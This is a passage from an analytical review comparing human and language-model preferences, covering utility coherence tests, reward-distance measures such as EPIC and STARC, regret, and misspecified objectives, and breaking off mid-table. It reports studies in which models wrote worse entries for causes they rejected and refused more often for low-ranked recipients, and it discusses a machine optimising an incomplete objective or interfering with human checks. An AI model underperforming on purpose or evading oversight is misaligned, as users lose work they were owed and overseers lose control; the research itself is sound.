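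We can't conclude that Gemma is more single-minded than a person, because the human answers come from many people and the model's all come from one system. Perhaps a quarter of the people always put status first, or perhaps everyone does so a quarter of the time. We can't tell which from the pooled votes. If the first is right, each person could have a single ranking, as Gemma does.

Gemma's single ranking on the Moral Machine doesn't fully describe the model either. Gemma still broke strong stochastic transitivity by about 3 percentage points more than noise would explain, so its answers contain some inconsistency that extra rankings didn't capture. On jokes, the same model had an effective 3.12 rankings, so whether one utility function describes a model may depend on the subject.

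If a model has several rankings, its average utilities can misdescribe every answer it gives. Each answer comes from one ranking, and two users who ask the same question may get answers from different ones. Comparing the person with each ranking separately, and reporting how often the model uses it, would be more informative.

### Whether preferences affect the work

People's preferences do more than rank outcomes. Someone who cares about pandas will presumably also work harder to save them. But in Zhou and Ackerman's sponsored writing competition, models did not write reliably better entries for outcomes in the top third of their own ranking than for those in the bottom third (a win rate of 51.2%). Their entries did improve when they were urged to make an effort (76.8%).

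The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is small. The effect didn't grow with the gap in utility between the two outcomes. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't produce better writing than a competition with no sponsor. The appeals did improve the models' work, so the models weren't already doing their best. Letting them reason before writing essays made no difference.

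The choice of tasks affects how much a null result means. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiments, mentions that strong appeals for effort did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, so a null result on one of those tests would have meant little.

Two other changes to the prompt did affect the writing. Models told they were "world-class" rather than "skilled" won 61.2% of comparisons. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, such as research into weapons that target ethnic groups, entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no stated cause, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals.

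The harmful causes complicate the conclusion that outcomes don't motivate these models. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to reject them, and did not measure the models' utilities for them. But any model that refuses to help with them would surely have ranked them near the bottom. The post also notes that high-ranked outcomes won significantly more often at the largest utility gaps. This effect came entirely from the policy proposals, and seemed to arise because models wrote worse for policies they ranked low. Models may therefore put less effort into causes they reject, even if they don't try harder for those they like.

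One reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell that the competition was fake. The reply was that the harmful causes had an effect in the same competition, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This is a fair answer, but the mention of a weapons programme could affect a model's response even if the model had recognised the competition as fake.

A more serious difficulty is that good work doesn't have to depend on liking the cause. A professional translator may prefer one charity to another but translate equally well for both. Developers train chatbots to do what users ask, so a chatbot that wrote worse essays for users whose charities it liked less would be defective. The experiment shows that the measured preferences don't act as incentives for these tasks, but they may still affect other behavior.

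Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked at more kinds of behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They measured how five frontier models ranked 72 possible donation recipients, then observed the models' behaviour in separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to give to | Rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
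| Dividing a hypothetical $100,000 between recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to advise on a recipient | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly to win money for a recipient | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, the reverse in one, no relation in two |
| Longer tasks carried out as an agent | None found |

The advice matches the preferences closely, but the two questions are nearly the same. A model that rates one recipient as doing more good than another will probably name it both times. Slama and colleagues also told the models that the decision was subjective, and they admit that this may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

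Refusals are better evidence, since nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Slama and colleagues repeated each request up to 100 times and counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models needed more attempts for recipients they ranked low. However, controversy could explain both results, since a model might rank a controversial recipient low and also refuse more often to discuss it.

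*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found gaps between predicted and actual behaviour even when the behaviour was itself a choice. It fitted preferences to models' questionnaire answers and used them to predict the models' choices in the last round of several games, where there is nothing left to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with. The size of the error for the other player's money or the environment depended on the game and the model.

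So a fitted utility function is a reasonable guide to what a model will recommend when a user asks it to choose between similar options, but a poor guide to how well the model will do a job. Someone deciding whether to let a chatbot allocate their donations should care about its utilities, but someone who wants a translation mostly doesn't need to.

### The same checks on people

Nobody appears to have run these checks on individual people. Ajayi and colleagues collected no human data, and the Moral Machine pools its human votes. When a reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* asked about a human baseline, the reply was that it was beyond the project's scope and budget.

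The lack of a human baseline matters most for the ladders. Ajayi and colleagues say that a coherent agent should score close to 100%, and every model fails by that standard. But people also contradict themselves, as they did in the experiments with budgets and lotteries. If 60% of a typical person's curves never fell, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would be about as coherent as the people it advises, whereas its score would be alarming if the human figure were 95%.

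A person couldn't take the full test, because the roughly 420,000 questions each model answered would take nearly 600 hours at five seconds each. Comparing one ladder with all 30 statements once takes only 210 questions, or about 18 minutes, so a few hundred volunteers could cover all the ladders several times. The models would have to take the same short version, because one answer per question gives a very different curve from 20 answers per question.

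Finding out whether one person has several rankings is harder, because the researcher has to ask the same questions many times, and people remember their answers. Spreading the questions over several weeks would help, though some people would change their minds in the meantime. The incentive test is easier to adapt. Researchers could ask people to rank some charities and write essays, promise a donation to one of the charities if an essay wins, and have judges compare the essays. Without that result, we can't say whether the models' indifference is peculiar to machines or whether competent human writers share it.

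### Coherent and still bad

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing the axioms more systematically by applying theorems like Afriat's to models' choices. If a set of choices passes such a test, some objective fits it, so no further test of the same choices can find the model irrational in that sense. The tests need no human labels, and researchers can generate as many questions as they like.

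The simplest test is whether the model's probabilities are consistent. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 50% chance to no rain. It should then be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 50p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends £1.10 to receive £1, whatever the weather. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities fits the laws of probability if and only if nobody can construct bets that guarantee such a loss. The largest guaranteed loss for a given total stake measures how incoherent the model is.

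GARP is the equivalent test for spending. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito devised a third test, which checks whether beliefs and utilities fit together. On Monday, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains costs twice as much as one that pays £1 if it stays dry, and a model buys three rain tickets and two dry ones. On Tuesday, the prices swap, and the model has ten times as much to spend on the same event. It buys 20 rain tickets and 30 dry ones.

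These purchases satisfy GARP, because the model couldn't have afforded Tuesday's tickets on Monday. But a cautious investor holds more of the more expensive ticket only if that outcome seems at least twice as likely as the other. Monday's purchase therefore implies a belief that rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, while Tuesday's implies that dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. No single belief fits both purchases, though the model may have changed its belief if it learned something about the weather in between. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to a language model.

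Andrews also suggests training models to do better on such tests by penalising them in proportion to their violations. That would make a utility function a more accurate description of the model, and a comparison with a person more meaningful. It wouldn't necessarily make the model's preferences closer to the person's. For example, a model that always spends half its budget on bread and half on cheese never violates GARP, even if the person dislikes cheese.

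Andrews says that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. Coherence may even make bad preferences more dangerous. If a model values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, but only in some wordings, training it to be consistent could either remove the bias or extend it to every wording, because both changes would reduce the penalty for inconsistency.

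## Measuring the distance between two utility functions and what it costs

A person and a machine usually agree on some things and disagree on others, so a researcher who has fitted a utility function to each will want to measure how far apart the two functions are. There are several ways to do this, but the person usually wants to know how much they would lose if the machine made their decisions. That loss can be large even when the two functions are almost identical by the usual measures.

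### Comparing a fixed list of outcomes

Rank correlation uses only the order of the outcomes. If each party ranks $n$ outcomes without ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of outcome $i$, then

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. It is 1 for the person and the machine in the library example, even though they choose differently when offered some gambles. Rank correlation also treats every place in the order alike. If two rankings of ten outcomes differ only in that two neighbours have swapped places, the correlation is 0.988 wherever the swap occurs. A swap of the ninth and tenth outcomes hardly matters to someone who wants the machine to pick the best option, but a swap of the first and second means that it picks the wrong one.

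Cosine similarity, which Mazeika and colleagues used to compare language models, also takes the sizes of the gaps into account:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

Multiplying either function by a positive number leaves the cosine unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. The library utilities (0, 6, 10 and 0, 20, 100) have a cosine of 0.94. Adding 100 to each of the person's utilities and 1,000 to each of the machine's raises it to 0.9998, although neither party's preferences have changed. Subtracting each party's mean first fixes this and turns the cosine into the Pearson correlation, which is 0.90 here.

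The correlation still depends heavily on which outcomes are on the list. The person and the machine that disagreed about the town's empty site have a correlation of −0.56 over the four uses. If we add a fifth outcome, a meteorite strike that both rate at −10, the correlation rises to 0.98, even though their preferences among the four uses haven't changed. One disaster distorts a list of 500 outcomes much less than a list of five, but a long list with many disasters on it would make almost any two parties look alike. It is safer to calculate the correlation separately within groups of outcomes that someone might really have to choose between.

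Differences in exchange rates don't have this problem. In the earlier example of parks and hospital beds, the person's rate is four times the machine's, with or without the meteorite. (Taking the logarithm of the ratio makes four times too high and four times too low count as equal disagreements.) But each rate covers only two goods, and it usually changes with how much of each the agent already has. The size of the difference also doesn't show whether it matters. For example, a machine that values blue pens nine times as highly as its user does, relative to black ones, will do little harm.

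### Comparing reward functions with EPIC

Reward functions are harder to compare, because potential shaping can change the reward for every step without changing the best behaviour. Comparing behaviour instead can miss differences in preferences. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, while a machine has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both go to A, so their behaviour looks the same. If A later becomes unreachable, the machine goes to C, the user's least favourite.

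Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed a distance between the reward functions themselves, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The first step is to remove any shaping. The reward $R(s,a,s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ becomes

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If someone has added a bonus for entering a state, the average reward for leaving that state is lower by the same bonus, so the two cancel.

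Suppose a commuter can be in the park or on the high street, and gets a reward of 1 for staying in the park. We then shape this reward with a potential of 10 for the park, using a discount factor of 0.8 and drawing both places equally often.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street to street | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Street to park | 0 | 8 | 0.2 |
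| Park to street | 0 | −10 | −0.7 |
| Park to park | 1 | −1 | 0.7 |

The correlation between the two middle columns is −0.02, so the rewards look unrelated. After the first step they are identical.

The second step is to calculate the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution. The third converts the correlation into a distance:

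$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71, and opposite ones 1. When rewards depend only on the state, EPIC simplifies to this last formula applied to the raw correlation. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this version. The library correlation of 0.90 would give a distance of 0.22. EPIC uses the same discount factor for the person and the machine, so it does not measure any difference in their patience.

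Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret. If a system behaves in the best way according to $R_B$ instead of $R_A$, its total discounted reward according to $R_A$ falls by at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward, and $K$ measures how much more often the two best policies make some move than the coverage distribution does. The bound holds even in untested environments, but it is loose. Any two policies that meet the condition on $K$ differ in return by at most $2K\lVert R_A\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$, however different the reward functions are, so the theorem helps only when the distance is below 1/8.

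In practice EPIC did better than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues used several methods to learn the reward for a simulated maze, in which a point has to get round a wall to a goal. They then trained a new policy on each learned reward and scored the policy by the true reward. They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the distance misleading. It matches the true reward except near a spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

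| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, a mixture | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

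Random moves seldom reach the mirage and an expert has no reason to go there, so under either test the most harmful reward in the table looks like the best copy. Only the mixture shows that it is a poor one, because it gets past the wall and then wanders. A questionnaire has the same weakness if it leaves out the outcome that the machine's utility function ranks highest.

### STARC and the bound that matters

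Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a paper that Gleave co-wrote, propose a family of distances with stronger guarantees. The first step, canonicalisation, removes shaping and one further ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to sun or rain with equal probability. A reward of 4 for sun and 0 for rain is then worth the same as 2 for each, so only the average matters to a choice of action. (It follows that the reward for an impossible move doesn't matter at all.) One formula that does both jobs is

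$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the state that the action really leads to, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward to expect from $s$ under some fixed policy, such as acting at random.

The second step, normalisation, divides the result by its own size $n$, for example the square root of the sum of its squares. The last step takes an ordinary distance $m$ between the two results:

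$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right).$$

To connect this with regret, let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns according to $R_1$. A machine that follows $R_2$ may switch from $\pi_1$ to any policy $\pi_2$ that $R_2$ rates at least as highly. As a share of everything at stake, the switch costs the owner of $R_1$

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)}{\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)}.$$

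Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any given environment, the worst such loss lies between $L\cdot d$ and $U\cdot d$ for two positive constants $L$ and $U$. The upper bound means that no switch can do much harm when the distance is small, and the lower bound means that some switch would do real harm when it is large. Any other distance with both properties differs from this one by at most a constant factor.

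EPIC has neither property. Its bound multiplies the distance by the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when there is little to gain or lose. Two commuters, for example, would both get a reward of 1,000 for teleporting to the office. One gets 1 for taking the park route and 0 for the high street, and the other gets the reverse. If the coverage distribution includes teleporting, the correlation is almost 1 and the EPIC distance is almost 0. But nobody can teleport, so a machine that serves one commuter always picks the worst available route for the other. Canonicalisation removes the teleporting reward before the comparison starts.

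Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same and regret is zero. Skalse and colleagues get their lower bound by holding the environment fixed. This limits its use for comparing a machine with a person, who may be most worried about what the machine would do in circumstances that haven't come up yet.

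Skalse and colleagues also calculated distances for 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small artificial environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and for DARD, a variant of EPIC that accounts for which moves are likely. It was 0.86 for the STARC distance that differed from EPIC only in its first step, and 0.87 with another choice of norm. In a continuous environment, where they had to estimate the distance from samples, two equivalent rewards came out 0.90 apart instead of 0, on a scale where opposite rewards should be 2 apart. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, but their absolute values were unreliable.

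### What has changed since

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) address missing data in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 moves. EPIC averages over all the pairs, including those for which nobody has observed a reward. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the first step so that the gaps have less effect. They object to STARC because it needs the values $V^\pi$, which can take nearly as much computation as training a policy. In one test, they inferred reward functions from agents' behaviour and used the distances to identify which agent each had come from. SRRD did this better than the older distances. This test is closer to comparing a person with a machine than most work in the field, because a researcher making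 that comparison also has only inferred rewards.

Developers now use EPIC as a measure of quality. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes a lower distance to the true reward as evidence that fine-tuning improved a reward model. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found that a lower distance did not go with better performance among reward functions written by a language model. In the methods it studied, the model writes a reward function for a simulated robot and revises it based on how the trained robot performs. On robot-arm tasks, the resulting rewards were 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random ones. Among the language model's rewards, the rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on the arm tasks and 0.08 on a set of simpler simulations.

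This doesn't contradict the maze results, where the good rewards were below 0.1 and the bad ones mostly above 0.4. Apparently, EPIC can distinguish a good copy from a bad one but can't rank middling copies. The theorem also gives no guarantee at 0.2.

The same study found that the benchmark's reward was a poor stand-in for what people want. Of 67 trained policies for making a humanoid robot walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters (two of the researchers) judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped backwards earned about as much. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends these distances when the true reward is available, which it never is for a person. EPIC and STARC ignore potential shaping, so they avoid the ambiguity it causes in inferred rewards, but any mistake about how the person plans or discounts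 the future directly affects the distance.

### What a disagreement costs

Regret measures the loss directly. As a share of the person's possible range, it needs no common unit.

Suppose a person values money $m$ and free time $h$ by $\sqrt m+\sqrt h$, and has 100 units to divide between them, so that $m+h=100$. An even split is best and gives $2\sqrt{50}=14.1$. Having only one of the two is worst and gives 10. A machine that plans the person's life weights the same terms 0.9 and 0.1. Its favourite plan is the one where a further unit of either good would add equally to its score,

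$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt m} = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt h},$$

so $m = 81h$, which means about 98.8 units of money and 1.2 of free time.

| Money | Free time | Person's utility | Machine's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| 98.8 | 1.2 | 11.0 | 9.1 |

Under the machine's best plan, the person loses 3.1 out of a possible 4.1, or 75% of the range. If the person's life starts in the first row, they have good reason to be pleased with the machine at first, because both utilities rise until the split is even. Most of the harm comes between the third and fourth rows, where the machine gains 7% of its range while the person loses 57% of theirs. If the machine stopped at 80 units of money, it would have 93% of its range, and the person would lose only 18% of theirs.

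Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would have left the person 7% worse off, so not every error in the weights does much harm. But a researcher might not notice the larger error. Suppose the researcher asks the person and the machine about four jobs, which offer 4, 16, 36 and 64 units of money with 1, 9, 25 and 36 units of free time. The better-paid jobs also leave more free time, so both rank the jobs identically, and the correlation between their utilities is 0.999. The disagreement is visible in their exchange rates. With equal amounts of money and free time, the person would give up one unit of money for one more of free time, and the machine only a ninth of a unit.

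Regret also has a direction, which a distance doesn't. If the person decides instead, the machine loses only 25% of its range.

A much smaller error can do even more damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states, which we can illustrate with concert tickets. To a music lover, an ordinary day is worth 0, a day of queueing is worth −1, and a concert day is worth 100. Tickets go on sale on 1% of ordinary days, so one round of waiting, queueing and listening takes 102 days on average and yields 99, or about 0.97 a day.

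Suppose a machine takes over the planning, with the same rewards except that it assigns 5 to queueing. Going to concerts would earn it about 1.03 a day, but queueing forever earns it 5 a day, so it stays in the queue. The music lover then gets −1 a day, the worst possible average. If we sample the three states equally, the EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.03, as low as for the best learned reward in the maze.

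A researcher could easily mistake something people do as a means to an end for something they enjoy. People join queues because of what comes afterwards, but the usual method of learning rewards from comparisons explains their choices only by the steps being compared. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps according to everything they expect to follow, the fitted reward for each state is, up to a constant, its long-run value. Queueing then looks enjoyable in itself. The error does the most damage when what people want is rare and the means to it is always available.

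Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this kind of failure an error-regret mismatch, in which the learned reward is accurate on the data but the policy trained on it does badly. They prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret. The mismatch arises mainly because training changes what the machine does, and so takes it to situations that were rare in the data. The usual precaution in training chatbots, a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, doesn't remove the problem.

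### Objectives that leave something out

The machine in the money example at least gives free time some weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when an objective omits something entirely. In their model the world has $L$ attributes, and the person's utility increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. The machine maximizes an objective that increases with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest.

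If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the machine's utility function ends up at its minimum. If one were higher, the machine could trade some of it for more of an attribute the function includes. A machine whose utility function included only money would leave the person with 100 units of money, no free time and a utility of 10. This is the worst outcome in the example, because free time can't fall below zero.

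The main theorem concerns cases without such a convenient floor. It has two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the possible states that give the person at least that much form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, the machine will eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low. This holds for every objective of this kind that leaves something out, and for every method of optimising it. The first condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete objective could rise without limit while the person kept returning to an acceptable state. One common case that meets this condition is when utility and resource use both add up across attributes, and each further increase in an attribute adds less utility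 per unit of resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can total at most 100. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, their sum is 16. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources to these two, the sum can rise to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being go to zero. In the paper, every choice of two attributes eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

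A NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) questioned how far the results apply to real settings. The concern is fair, because the machine in the theorem optimises completely and for ever, and nobody changes its objective or turns it off. The theorem also does not show how long the good period lasts, which is what a user would most like to know.

The paper relaxes some of these assumptions. If the machine has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain on its objective is a gain for the person, though it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. When the person has 20 units of money and 80 of free time, they value an extra unit of money more than a unit of free time, so a machine that only maximises money is helpful at first. If the person checks often and stops the machine when money reaches 50, they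 get the best possible result from a badly incomplete objective. This works only if the machine wastes nothing, makes only small changes between checks, and doesn't interfere with the checks.

### Whether anyone could write human values down

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that nobody knows how to leave nothing out of a machine's utility function, which would be an obvious response to the theorem. They imagine a Golem Genie, an immensely powerful and entirely literal being that will return in fifty years to enforce throughout the universe whatever moral principles we give it. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience. If told to minimise suffering, it kills everyone painlessly. If told to satisfy people's desires, it may find it easiest to rewire people so that they desire only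 to lie on the ground. They admit that these examples don't prove every principle would fail, but two thousand years of moral philosophy haven't produced one that most philosophers would trust the genie to enforce.

They also cite evidence from psychology and neuroscience, including the experiment with the swapped photographs. The brain seems to value options partly by habit and partly by thinking about consequences, and it usually values them relative to a changing reference point. They mention experiments in which smells affected moral judgements, but such findings have a poor replication record, and the argument doesn't depend on them.

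The argument assumes that somebody has to write the values down. One reply is that nobody had to do this for language models, which picked up what they know of human values from text. A current chatbot can explain why people would hate to be rewired to lie on the ground, so it isn't literal in the way the genie is. The models also predict people's choices fairly well, as Claude did with lotteries in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. If a machine can predict what people would think of an outcome, it seems to have the complicated function that Muehlhauser and Helm considered so hard to specify.

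This is a good reply to the claim that human values are too complex for a machine to represent, but it doesn't show that the machine will act on those values. One could try to fix this by making the predictions the objective, but then the machine would search for whatever outcome gets the highest predicted approval, and the predictions have mostly been tested on ordinary outcomes.

Muehlhauser and Helm anticipated this difficulty when they discussed machines that learn ethics from examples. They repeat an old and possibly apocryphal story about a neural network trained to spot tanks in photographs of a forest. All the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy one, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. They worry that a very powerful machine would create situations unlike any in its examples. The disagreement is therefore about whether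 a model's predictions stay accurate for the outcomes a strong optimiser would pick. Like the four jobs, accuracy on everyday choices is only weak evidence of this.

Muehlhauser and Helm recommend aiming at what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had, so even perfect predictions of present-day judgements would not satisfy them. These preferences might also be simpler and more consistent than present ones, but no data set records them, so nobody can yet check a model's predictions of them.

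## People and language models compared on money, risk and ways of life

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* compared how 347 Americans and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, spent the same budgets. The model is long obsolete, but the results show how a machine can score almost perfectly on consistency with little sign of having preferences.

The model was given the role of "a human decision maker" and was also told to choose the solutions it liked most, so it is unclear whether it was imitating a person or answering for itself. In each decision it divided 100 points between two goods at given prices. The two goods were either assets that paid out in equally likely events, money today and money in a month, money for the chooser and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes.

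GPT made 25 decisions about each pair of goods, and the experimenters repeated the exercise 100 times. They scored the decisions on Afriat's efficiency index, where 1 means that some utility function fits all 25. GPT averaged at least 0.997 for every pair, while people averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), the test of consistency, was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed it.

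The experimenters also fitted a utility function to each side's pooled choices. At the values they found, all four kinds of decision come down to maximising

$$\alpha x_1^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,x_2^{\rho},$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of the two goods, $\alpha$ is the weight on the first, and $\rho$ governs how strongly the chooser favours the cheaper one. (For the risky assets, $\alpha$ is the weight on whichever pays more.) The table applies the fitted functions to a budget on which each point buys 2 units of the first good or 3 of the second.

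| First good | Second good | Points people spend on the first | Points GPT spends on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One risky asset | The other risky asset | 28 | 39 |
| Money today | Money in a month | 0 | 42 |
| Money for oneself | Money for a stranger | 79 | 42 |
| Meat | Tomatoes | 57 | 41 |

People treat these as four different problems, but GPT gives nearly the same answer to all of them. That answer is close to 40, the result of splitting the points in the ratio 2 to 3. This rule uses only the two exchange rates in the question. The formula gives exactly the same split when $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are both 0.5, so a program that followed the rule would pass GARP perfectly even if it had no preferences about risk, delay, strangers or tomatoes.

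GPT's consistency also depended on how the experimenters presented the choices. When they replaced "1 point buys so many units" with "1 unit costs so many points", its average consistency index fell to 0.70 for giving and to about 0.9 for the other three kinds of decision. When GPT had to choose from a list of 11 options, the index fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. People's consistency also fell, but by less.

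The study also found much less variety among GPT's 100 runs than among the people. This is expected, because every run came from one model at a temperature of 0. It would have been fairer to compare the runs with one person answering 100 times.

### Gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between gambles. The prompts assigned the models no role, so the models were answering for themselves. There were three basic choices:

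- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96;
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain;
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4.

Each also appeared as a choice between losses. Some questions stated the probabilities, but 48 of every 54 questions for the models gave only a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble.

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, chose much like a hypothetical agent that always takes the higher average payout. Correlations with that agent were between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparisons between pairs of open-weight models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference. For example, the ordinary version of Qwen 2.5 with seven billion parameters behaved like a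 conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model.

Neither group resembled people. Of the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of only 0.42. People's correlation with the payout maximiser was 0.14, which Ge and colleagues attribute to their selection of gambles that bring out human departures from the theory.

Someone who turns down the higher expected payout need not be irrational, though Ge and colleagues call maximising it rational. A person whose utility is the square root of the money would take a certain 3,500 over an 80% chance of 5,000, because $\sqrt{3500}$ is about 59 and $0.8 \times \sqrt{5000}$ is about 57. Reasoning models were closer to risk-neutral, but risk neutrality is itself a preference, and a cautious investor might not share it. Not all models share it either, since every model in Buchanan and Foster's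 portfolio task was risk-averse.

Conversational models differ from the payout maximiser partly because of a weakness that people mostly lack. These models often changed their choice when the order of the options changed, or when gains became losses. People did so much less, and in both respects they were more like the reasoning models.

When a list of past payoffs replaced the probabilities, the leading models' answers moved towards the human answers and away from those of the payout maximiser. The shift was modest for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. People, by contrast, came closer to the payout maximiser when they saw only the list.

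Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory, which lead to opposite conclusions about whether people and models differ in their attitude to risk or only in how consistently they choose. In both versions, the value of a sum of money is the sum raised to some power, and a power of 1 means no curvature. In one version, the power is 0.87 for people and between 0.79 and 0.93 for the leading models, so they differ almost entirely in how erratic their choices are. In the other, it is 0.04 for people, which is extreme risk aversion. The two versions fit about equally well, and three pairs of gambles are too few to decide between them. Ge and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact values.

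The first version also implies that people choose between losses almost at random. But Ge and colleagues pooled everyone's answers, so this may only mean that people disagree with each other.

A comparison of people and models can also go wrong if it uses choices from one and prices from the other. The post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment with four models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models tended to choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth. Psychologists have known about the same reversal in people since the 1970s.

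### Preferences and beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models 16 well-known questions from psychology. The newest models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. They gave the models no role in the main experiment. The human answers came from the original studies, so the paper compares the models with what most people chose decades ago rather than with a matched group.

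In one of the six questions about preferences, the respondent receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a coin toss for another $1,000 or nothing. In a second scenario, the respondent receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss that loses $1,000 or nothing. Both scenarios offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first scenario and the gamble in the second, which is inconsistent with any utility function over final wealth.

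The other ten questions have correct answers and concern beliefs about things like how much a small sample shows or whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. The table counts the questions on which a model gave the typical human answer, or the correct one, more than half the time.

| | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Correct on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
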